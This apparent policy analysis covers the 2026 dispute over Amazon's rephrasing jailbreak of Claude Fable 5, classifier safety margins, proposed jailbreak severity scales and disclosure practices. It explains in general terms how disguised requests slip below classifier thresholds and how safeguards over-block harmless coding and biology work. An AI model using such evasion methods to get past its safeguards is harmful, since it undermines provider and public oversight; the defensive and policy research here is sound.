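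Anthropic could have taken Fable 5 down temporarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. thezvi considers the finding trivial but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it talked to the White House. Anthropic's argument about halting the whole industry is strong against a long recall for a minor jailbreak but weaker against a pause of a day or two, which would have disrupted customers much less than what followed.

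Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The Verge later traced the suspicion to a brief incident some weeks earlier, according to thezvi, so the suspicion adds little evidence against Fable 5's safeguards.

### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Moussouris denied that Amazon bypassed anything. Defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she thinks a model that helps with this is working as intended. She warned that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Willison agreed, calling security holes the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

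Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the reported results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They added that Fable 5's safeguards blocked such basic defensive tasks that security workers were joking about them on launch day. The signatories know the field well, but Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is weaker evidence about the technique than her own account.

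Amazon's technique counts as a jailbreak if the word means getting output that the provider meant to block. Fable 5 refused to review the code, then did much the same work when asked in different words. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards block such tasks on purpose, even though most of them are harmless. Moussouris is in effect arguing that Anthropic shouldn't have blocked the task, which may well be right but is a separate question from whether the technique is a jailbreak.

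The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the episode. Anthropic, the only source for this, says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The judgement is striking because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. However, it concerns the safeguards as a whole, and strong safeguards can still have a weak spot like the one Amazon found.

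Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the government's letter. CNAS argues that CAISI and the National Security Agency should run a permanent process to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. In June, Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, though as the maker of Fable 5 it had an obvious interest in the result.

### How the safety margin works

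Anthropic's main technical defence was that Amazon had only reached the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones score 70 or more. If the provider sets the threshold at 70, the classifier blocks exactly the dangerous requests, as long as nobody disguises them. A jailbreak that disguises requests and lowers their scores by 20 points would let through dangerous requests that would otherwise score 70 to 89. If the provider adds a safety margin by setting the threshold at 45, the same jailbreak helps only requests that would otherwise score below 65, and none of those is dangerous. But the classifier then also blocks every undisguised request that scores from 45 to 69, and many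 users with ordinary questions will notice.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. In late June the company classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. Amazon's case looks slightly worse than a request in the margin, because Anthropic lists finding security vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests, but it still fits the definition. Techzine, which is suspicious of Anthropic's wish to write rules for the whole industry, also considered the bypass minor at most.

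The margin protects only against disguises that lower a request's score by a limited amount. A universal jailbreak could bring almost any request below the threshold, however low the provider sets it. The defence also relies on the classifier giving higher scores to more dangerous requests, but an attacker may find a dangerous task that looks routine.

A wide margin also creates a political problem. Blocking more harmless requests creates more ways to get past a block without obtaining anything dangerous, and anyone who finds one can truthfully report it as a bypass of the safeguards. If Fable 5 had accepted requests to review code for security problems, as GPT-5.5 did, Amazon's researchers would have had no refusal to get around.

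### The new classifier

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington on the weekend after the order, and talks continued for two weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to a selected group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it.

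The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that controlled technology will reach the wrong people. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

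Claude Fable 5 returned with a retrained safety classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

This changes little for the flaws in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration, so a blocked user may get roughly the same answer from it. The patch is useful only if the technique would also have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 can do things that Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic maintained that the technique had revealed no such abilities. By Anthropic's account, then, the new classifier was mostly a precaution and a condition for bringing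 the model back.

The 99% figure covers only the specific technique in the report, not variants such as the same request in other words or spread over several steps. Anthropic calls the whole set of safeguards strong, but its announcement gives no figure for variants. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the share of successful attacks that survived the best defence was 16 times as large for variants as for the originals. That experiment used different models and attacks, so its numbers don't carry over to Fable 5, but the new classifier will probably also do worse on variants than on the reported technique.

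Variants of this jailbreak are also unusually hard to block. Most jailbreaks contain something odd, such as an encoded passage or an elaborate story, that a classifier can learn to recognise. But Amazon's researchers made a request that programmers routinely make, so a classifier that caught every rewording of it would also have to block a lot of normal programming.

Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Fable 5's new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but didn't say how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocks on basic biology questions in the days after the model's return. These complaints suggest that the effect on users was noticeable, but they don't show how large it was.

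Moussouris saw her prediction confirmed. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she calls routine coding and debugging "the daily work of defense" and argues that the new limits hurt defenders with the least help the most. Large organisations may get Mythos 5 through Anthropic's vetting, but most of those who need it never will, while attackers can use foreign or downloaded models. Her argument is persuasive for simple flaws, which many models can find. It is less persuasive for tasks at which Fable 5 is clearly better than any model an attacker could otherwise get, because blocking those tasks denies attackers a capability they lack.

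### What Anthropic promised the government

The return came with conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that the department kept the right to impose a licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

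Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. Before it releases a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working beside them. When it discovers a significant jailbreak, it will investigate quickly, notify the relevant agencies and give them the new safeguards to test independently. It will share its threat reports before publishing them and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It will also provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and work on a voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

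Early notification could prevent a repeat of 12 June, when Anthropic and the government argued about a report that one side said it had not seen in detail. Independent tests of a patch would also help, particularly if the testers tried variants of the jailbreak. But neither Lutnick's reported terms nor Anthropic's list specifies how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may demand a withdrawal, or how long a provider has to fix it. Anthropic wants those decisions to follow a transparent process set out in law.

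Nolan reports a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the order could also discourage AI developers from being open with the government about their models. A provider that expects a narrow jailbreak to take its product off the market for weeks has a reason to keep quiet about the next one. Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks helps counter that incentive, but the company still judges which ones are significant.

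### Loosening the biology classifier in August

Fable 5's biology safeguards moved in the opposite direction, from very strict to more permissive. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it had not yet trained a classifier that could reliably separate such work from ordinary medicine. The two can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

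On 7 August, 59 days after launch, Anthropic released an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected the largest change in everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and it also opened more clinical work to healthcare professionals. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, and those requests now go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is still unusable for professional biology research and plans to give researchers vetted access instead.

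Anthropic could work in this order because it had launched the model with a strict classifier. It could take its time over the new classifier while the strict one stayed in place, and users could still work with the model on other subjects. If it had launched with a permissive classifier and then discovered a serious jailbreak, it would have had to tighten the rules in a hurry, as it did for cybersecurity in June.

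The 85% figure refers to how often the system switches to the weaker model in Anthropic's own tests. It doesn't measure whether attackers can now get dangerous answers more easily. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "generally" still triggers on harmful and ambiguous requests, but it published no attack success rates from before and after the change. Part of the improvement came from a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from ambiguous ones, which need not weaken the defence. Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin so that fewer requests fall inside it, and a dangerous request therefore needs less disguise to get past the classifier.

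## Rating a jailbreak to decide how fast to respond

When Anthropic and the US government argued over Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. By November there were two draft scales, one from Anthropic and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Both are for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and so far they cover only cybersecurity.

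### Why providers can't fix everything at once

Testers can find jailbreaks faster than a provider can fix them. When the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, it found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Anthropic usually allows one to ten days for a classifier fix. At that pace, fixing 448 jailbreaks one at a time would take between 15 months and 12 years. The actual work would be much smaller, because the testers combined publicly known techniques in their attacks. Many of the 448 probably exploit the same weakness, and a good patch would stop a whole group of them. The provider would still have to decide which group to fix first.

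Every fix also takes staff time and may block more harmless requests, as Fable 5's new classifier did. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the drawbacks of an urgent fix may well outweigh its benefit, and the provider would do better to wait for the next planned retraining.

Software companies have had to decide how fast to respond to flaws for decades. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. A similar score for jailbreaks existed before the 2026 drafts, but it mostly measures how widely a technique works. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, bases 25% of the score on the share of vendors affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and 30% on output quality. In its example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models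 and two of three subjects, with output quality of 80%, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula does not account for whether attackers could have got the same output elsewhere.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

That question is central to the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published as an early draft in July 2026. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

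- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
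- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one receives the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

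Capability gain depends on skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on skill at using language models. A jailbreak could require a very experienced prompt writer and still produce nothing useful to a professional hacker.

Adding the scores makes sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic. The danger of a jailbreak depends on something like the product of how much it helps, how many targets it works on and how many people can use it, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. But a zero score doesn't make the total zero, as a zero factor would in a product, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high total by being broad, easy and public. Anthropic prevents this by stopping the scoring and assigning CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

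The total gives a provisional level, which the scorer may raise but not lower. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may be much worse when combined with other unpatched jailbreaks.

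A correction like this is needed because, once capability gain is above zero, an extra point of it counts no more than a point on any other axis. So a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly but is broad, easy and public can outscore one that is narrow, difficult and secret but gives a skilled team a devastating flaw to exploit. The scorer can raise the second jailbreak's level only if they notice the problem.

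Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds, though it has described the response only for the most severe class. For that class, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. This is a very high bar, and it includes active use by attackers, which none of the four axes measures.

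### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic scores a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw, supposing that it happened at different dates.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak gives an attacker a way into a huge number of servers before their owners know they need protection, so the capability gain is high. If the technique works only on Log4Shell, its breadth is zero, which keeps the total down. The scorer could then raise the level, because Anthropic lists an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

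If someone uses the same jailbreak today, the model gives the same answer, but security scanners already detect Log4Shell. The attacker gains nothing, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if it is public and takes no skill to use.

Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because the score describes the flaw itself. A CJS level instead describes what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. This is more useful for deciding what to fix, but it takes more work, since the scorer has to find out what other tools can do. That is easy for Log4Shell, but for an unpublished flaw the scorer has to try several rival models and, if they all fail, judge whether a better prompt would have succeeded.

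Anthropic applies a similar test when it decides what Fable 5 should block. It aims to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It regards finding easier flaws as low-risk, although the safety margin still blocks many of those requests. As other models improve, more of the work that Fable 5 blocks should become low-risk by this definition.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

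The Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework is still a work in progress, that comments are open until 21 December, and that the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

The framework has two categories. Severity consists of capability gain and capability scope, and likelihood consists of ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A scorer gives each of these four factors a score from 0 to 3, and the two categories together produce a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware describes the ends of each range as follows:

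| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by someone highly skilled | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
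| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower a jailbreak's rating. A jailbreak with no gain can't be rated serious just because it is easy to find and use. Presumably a very large gain also rules out a trivial rating for an obscure jailbreak, which would reduce the need for discretionary increases like those Anthropic allows.

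Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model jailbroken into flooding a website with traffic until the site fails. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better. The Forum still expects providers to handle a jailbreak with zero gain through their ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to rank successful jailbreaks so that organisations can fix the most serious ones first, and that the Forum will test the first version on different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware finds the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's. Anthropic may have helped to write it, but Tom's Hardware had no confirmation.

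### One jailbreak on both scales

Despite their similarities, the two drafts would treat the same case somewhat differently. Suppose a researcher spends a week on a model and finds a prompt that makes it search any program for one type of flaw. The model does this as well as it would without safeguards, which is slightly better than models anyone can download. A beginner can get the prompt to work on the first try. The researcher tells only the provider.

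| What the scorer rates | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Low, perhaps 1 out of 4 | 3 out of 3 |
| Breadth or scope | Low, since it finds only one type of flaw | Perhaps 1 out of 3 |
| Ease of use | High | 3 out of 3 |
| Ease of finding the technique | 0 | 1 or 2 out of 3 |

The largest difference is in capability gain. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with the attacker's other tools, and in this example the advantage is small. The Forum uses the same comparison for a score of 0, but its top score depends on how close the jailbroken model comes to the same model without safeguards. The two comparisons give similar results for the world's most capable model, because removing its safeguards gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The results can differ a lot for a model that is only slightly ahead. Scorers could reasonably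 disagree about the 3 in this example, so it would help if the Forum said which comparison takes priority.

The scales also treat secrecy differently. Anthropic gives a 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. The Forum's score depends on how hard the technique is to find, and a week's work without special access is not very hard. If the researcher posted the prompt online, Anthropic's score would jump from 0 to the maximum in a day, while the Forum's would rise by only a point or two. The Forum's approach seems safer for deciding how fast to respond, because although secrecy reduces the immediate danger, somebody else could find the same prompt next week.

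If a freely available model later became just as good at finding this type of flaw, the capability gain would fall to zero on both scales.

### The CNAS axes and a role for government

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, four days before Anthropic first outlined its scale. Its proposal was for the US government, which needed a way to judge reported jailbreaks for itself. The axes are:

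- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many in one domain, or for many across several domains.
- Depth: whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to help with severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
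- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one sophisticated team to everybody who can read a published prompt.

Depth is the most useful addition. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and an attacker whose jailbreak works for only one answer still has to do most of them. If the jailbreak lasts through hours of independent work, the model can do those steps instead. The Forum's ease-of-deployment criterion partly covers this because automated jailbreaks score higher on it, but a jailbreak can be easy to use and still stop working after one reply. Universality also extends beyond cybersecurity, so it would distinguish a jailbreak that works only for hacking from one that also works for biological weapons. But CNAS doesn't give the axes numbers or a rule for combining them, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about the overall severity.

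Under the CNAS plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. They would also run a permanent office to reproduce reported jailbreaks, assess how severe each one is, pass information to the rest of the government and decide what could safely be made public.

The government would then match the response to the risk. The options for the model range from a patch to cutting off public access, with broader safeguard fixes and user identity checks in between. Officials could also help protect likely targets. If a jailbreak made it easier to attack hospitals, for instance, they could help hospitals secure their networks, which would be useful even if the provider couldn't fix the jailbreak quickly. These intermediate steps would have given the government more options in June. CNAS doesn't say how severe a jailbreak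 must be to justify each step, so officials could still go straight to a shutdown.

### Whether providers can grade themselves

Providers have an interest in low severity scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. In his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity.

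Anthropic's rule against lowering a score offers less protection than it seems to. It applies only after the scorer has rated the four axes, so a scorer who wants a low result can rate the axes low. Capability gain is especially important because a zero on that axis makes the overall rating CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique for getting past Fable 5 produced nothing that other models couldn't also produce, so it would probably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic argued something very close to this during the dispute and wrote the scale afterwards. The rule about zero capability gain may still be right, but this history is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to compare the technique's output with what other models can produce.

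Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work. They also want every developer to publish its scoring rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Under their proposal, a researcher who disagreed with a score could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to count each such case in its published statistics. Eventually, they would hand the grading to an independent organisation.

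Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* similarly argues for moving control of the scale away from the companies. It favours OWASP, a security body that is developing a wider scoring system for AI flaws. The author discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

There are practical reasons to let the provider score a jailbreak first. It can run the model without safeguards to see exactly what the jailbreak unlocks, which outsiders usually can't. It also has to start work before an independent panel could meet. An appeal would mostly improve how the provider scores later jailbreaks, since most urgent decisions would be made before the expert reported.

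### A baseline that moves

Because both scales measure capability gain against existing tools, the same jailbreak can score differently from year to year. Tom's Hardware points out that a 0 in 2026 probably won't mean the same thing in 2028. A provider's scores can therefore fall because competitors have caught up, even if its safeguards haven't improved. Recording the date and the tools used for each comparison would make old scores easier to interpret.

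A jailbreak's severity relative to the baseline can also rise when the provider releases a more capable model. Suppose a provider rates a jailbreak as harmless because the model is no better at hacking than free alternatives. If the jailbreak still works on the provider's next model, which is much better at hacking, it now gives attackers more help than those alternatives do. A provider that never fixed the jailbreak should test it again before each release.

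A more troubling problem is that the least protected model can lower the scores of all the others. If Grok is as good at some task as a better-guarded model, and attackers can jailbreak Grok easily, then a jailbreak of the better-guarded model gives them little they couldn't already get. The low score is correct, because fixing that jailbreak alone wouldn't stop many attackers. But if every provider reasons this way, none has a reason to fix its model first. CNAS's proposal to test each jailbreak on all the leading models would help, because an office that found the same weakness in several of them could ask all the providers to fix it together.

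A fixed baseline would still be worse, because providers would spend more and more time blocking things any free model could do, and would wrongly block legitimate users in the process.

### From a score to a deadline

Neither scale sets deadlines for responding. A CJS-3 jailbreak is several times more serious than a CJS-2, but Anthropic hasn't said how quickly it must fix either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies set these deadlines alone and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

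Experience with CVSS suggests that setting a fixed number of days for each level would work badly. For years the US government based its agencies' deadlines mainly on CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that ranking flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. The scores did not reflect whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now sets priorities with a decision procedure that includes such factors. A separate system, which predicts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, can achieve the same protection with an eighth of the repair work.

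The jailbreak scales leave out much of the same information. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live computer systems. The same jailbreak can work on both, but it is far more dangerous on the second. Kumari reports that Microsoft also judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. A provider often doesn't know what its customers have connected to the model, so the customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

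Providers can use offline monitoring to check whether a jailbreak is being used, while traditional software companies often can't see what happens on their customers' machines. A provider could then prioritize a moderately severe jailbreak that fifty accounts were using over a worse one with no sign of use. Monitoring can miss well-disguised attacks, so finding no sign of use would justify only a short delay.

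A deadline for the complete fix would also be hard to keep, because the time a fix takes depends on what went wrong. Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's level because no quick fix exists, so some of the most urgent jailbreaks will be the slowest to repair. A more realistic policy would set one deadline for the first protective step, such as limiting access to the affected capability, and a later one for the lasting repair. Anthropic already promises something similar for the most severe class, where it commits to starting preliminary measures at once but sets no date for finishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each model's jailbreaks take to fix. Outsiders could then check whether providers fix the jailbreaks with the highest scores first.

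## Who is told: secrecy about the jailbreak and about the defence

Outsiders can check how fast a provider fixes jailbreaks only if they are told that the jailbreaks exist. Providers often prefer to say nothing. They may be protecting the jailbreak itself, meaning the technique that got past the safeguards, or the defence, meaning what the safeguards block, how they work, and whether they have just acted on a particular request. A provider can be open about one and secretive about the other. For example, Anthropic has published a long list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, but it forbids testers in its biology bounty from describing jailbreaks that it has already fixed.

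### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

In 2026 the rules for reporting a jailbreak depended on the company and the subject. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive the questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's newest model. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or details of the classifiers, questions, models or other participants. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever they submit.

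OpenAI has similar terms. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with $25,000 for the first person to get answers to all five of its biology questions with one universal prompt. Participants must sign an NDA that covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers still have to apply and sign an NDA.

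OpenAI also runs a public bounty, but jailbreaks are outside its scope (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty mostly covers problems such as hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a much less restrictive programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay finders. They may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

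Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cybersecurity because of pressure from the US government, not because of the risks themselves. Another possible reason is that software owners can fix a flaw that a jailbreak reveals, but nobody can take back instructions for growing a pathogen. That is a good reason to keep the model's answers about pathogens secret for ever, but a weaker reason never to describe the jailbreak technique.

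Google leaves jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounties. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

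The argument about sessions is weak when a jailbreak helps someone make weapons, because the victims are not the people using the model. Duplicates are a real problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI limit it by paying only for universal jailbreaks and keeping the final decision for themselves. The endless supply of jailbreaks is a reason not to promise a complete fix, but Google could still benefit from hearing about the ones people have found.

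Google launched a new AI bug bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000 for the most serious attacks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks remained out of scope and that Google asked people to report them through its products' feedback functions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content, but neither let them describe a technique.

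Meta accepts reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Its rules don't mention jailbreaks, most of which would fall outside that description. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives a separate form for reporting risky content from its Llama models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed much the same limits at Google and Meta, so little seems to have changed in a year.

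xAI, the company behind Grok, directs jailbreak reports to an email address outside its paid bounty. On its *Trust & Safety* page, it promises to take "every report seriously". Barton-Cooper used the address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way of knowing.

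Someone who finds a jailbreak can also report it to a third party. The bounty programme 0DIN covers models including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, and its *Program Scope* lists rewards from $500 to $15,000. But a payment from 0DIN doesn't oblige Google or Meta to fix anything.

The two models in which FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in July were Grok and Gemini, and neither developer's own bounty programme pays for jailbreak reports. Two companies are too few to show that paying for reports reduces the number of jailbreaks, and companies that spend more on safeguards are probably also more willing to pay for reports.

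### Reasons to keep a jailbreak secret

Anyone can use a published jailbreak until the provider fixes it, and even a quick fix may take days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want much more disclosure, but they oppose posting a powerful jailbreak openly before it is fixed. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks.

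This argument supports silence until the fix, but both biology bounties also require silence afterwards. The best argument for continued silence is that a jailbreak patch rarely stops every variant, so attackers can build on a published technique. The technique may also work unchanged on another company's model. A software patch more often removes the flaw completely, so publishing the details afterwards is safer.

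How much disclosing a jailbreak helps attackers depends on how much detail the finder publishes. A complete prompt can save an attacker weeks of work, but a statement that the attack spread a request over several messages would save very little, because researchers have already described many such attacks.

### Reasons to tell others

Secrecy leaves other providers exposed. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models and the finder tells only one company, anyone else who knows the technique can still use it on the other three after that company fixes it. This situation is common because flaws in one AI system often occur in others with similar training data or designs, as Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

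In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find an ordinary security flaw in several AI services to report it to each organisation. The biology bounty, however, forbids participants to report a jailbreak to other organisations unless Anthropic consents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether OpenAI's agreement allows a report to a second company. Providers can pass on the information themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement to do so among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use this agreement.

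Secrecy also makes fixes hard to check. The person who found a jailbreak is often the best one to test whether the patch stops reworded versions of it, but an NDA prevents them from telling the public if the patch fails. During the dispute over Fable 5, Moussouris could correct some of the claims about Amazon's report only because Anthropic had chosen to show it to her, and a provider that chooses who sees the evidence can choose somebody sympathetic.

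Some finders will refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Moussouris, whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They also quote a Hacker News commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". Such comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away, but those who stay away have few good options, and some will post their jailbreaks on social media. A provider that insists on permanent silence may therefore see more jailbreaks published without warning.

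Finders also face legal risks. Testing a model for harmful answers generally breaks the provider's usage policy, and the legal protection that companies promise security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. For providers, ignoring a report may seem legally safer than answering it, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help somebody sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as an explanation for providers' silence, but they don't give an example of a company ignoring a report for this reason.

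### Secrecy with an end date

Software security has a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, giving the company time to fix it, and publishes after the fix or after an agreed delay, called the embargo. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which finders could still privately warn other affected companies.

Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has managed the disclosure of flaws that affect several companies. It takes reports, helps the companies coordinate their fixes and publishes an advisory afterwards, so no single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

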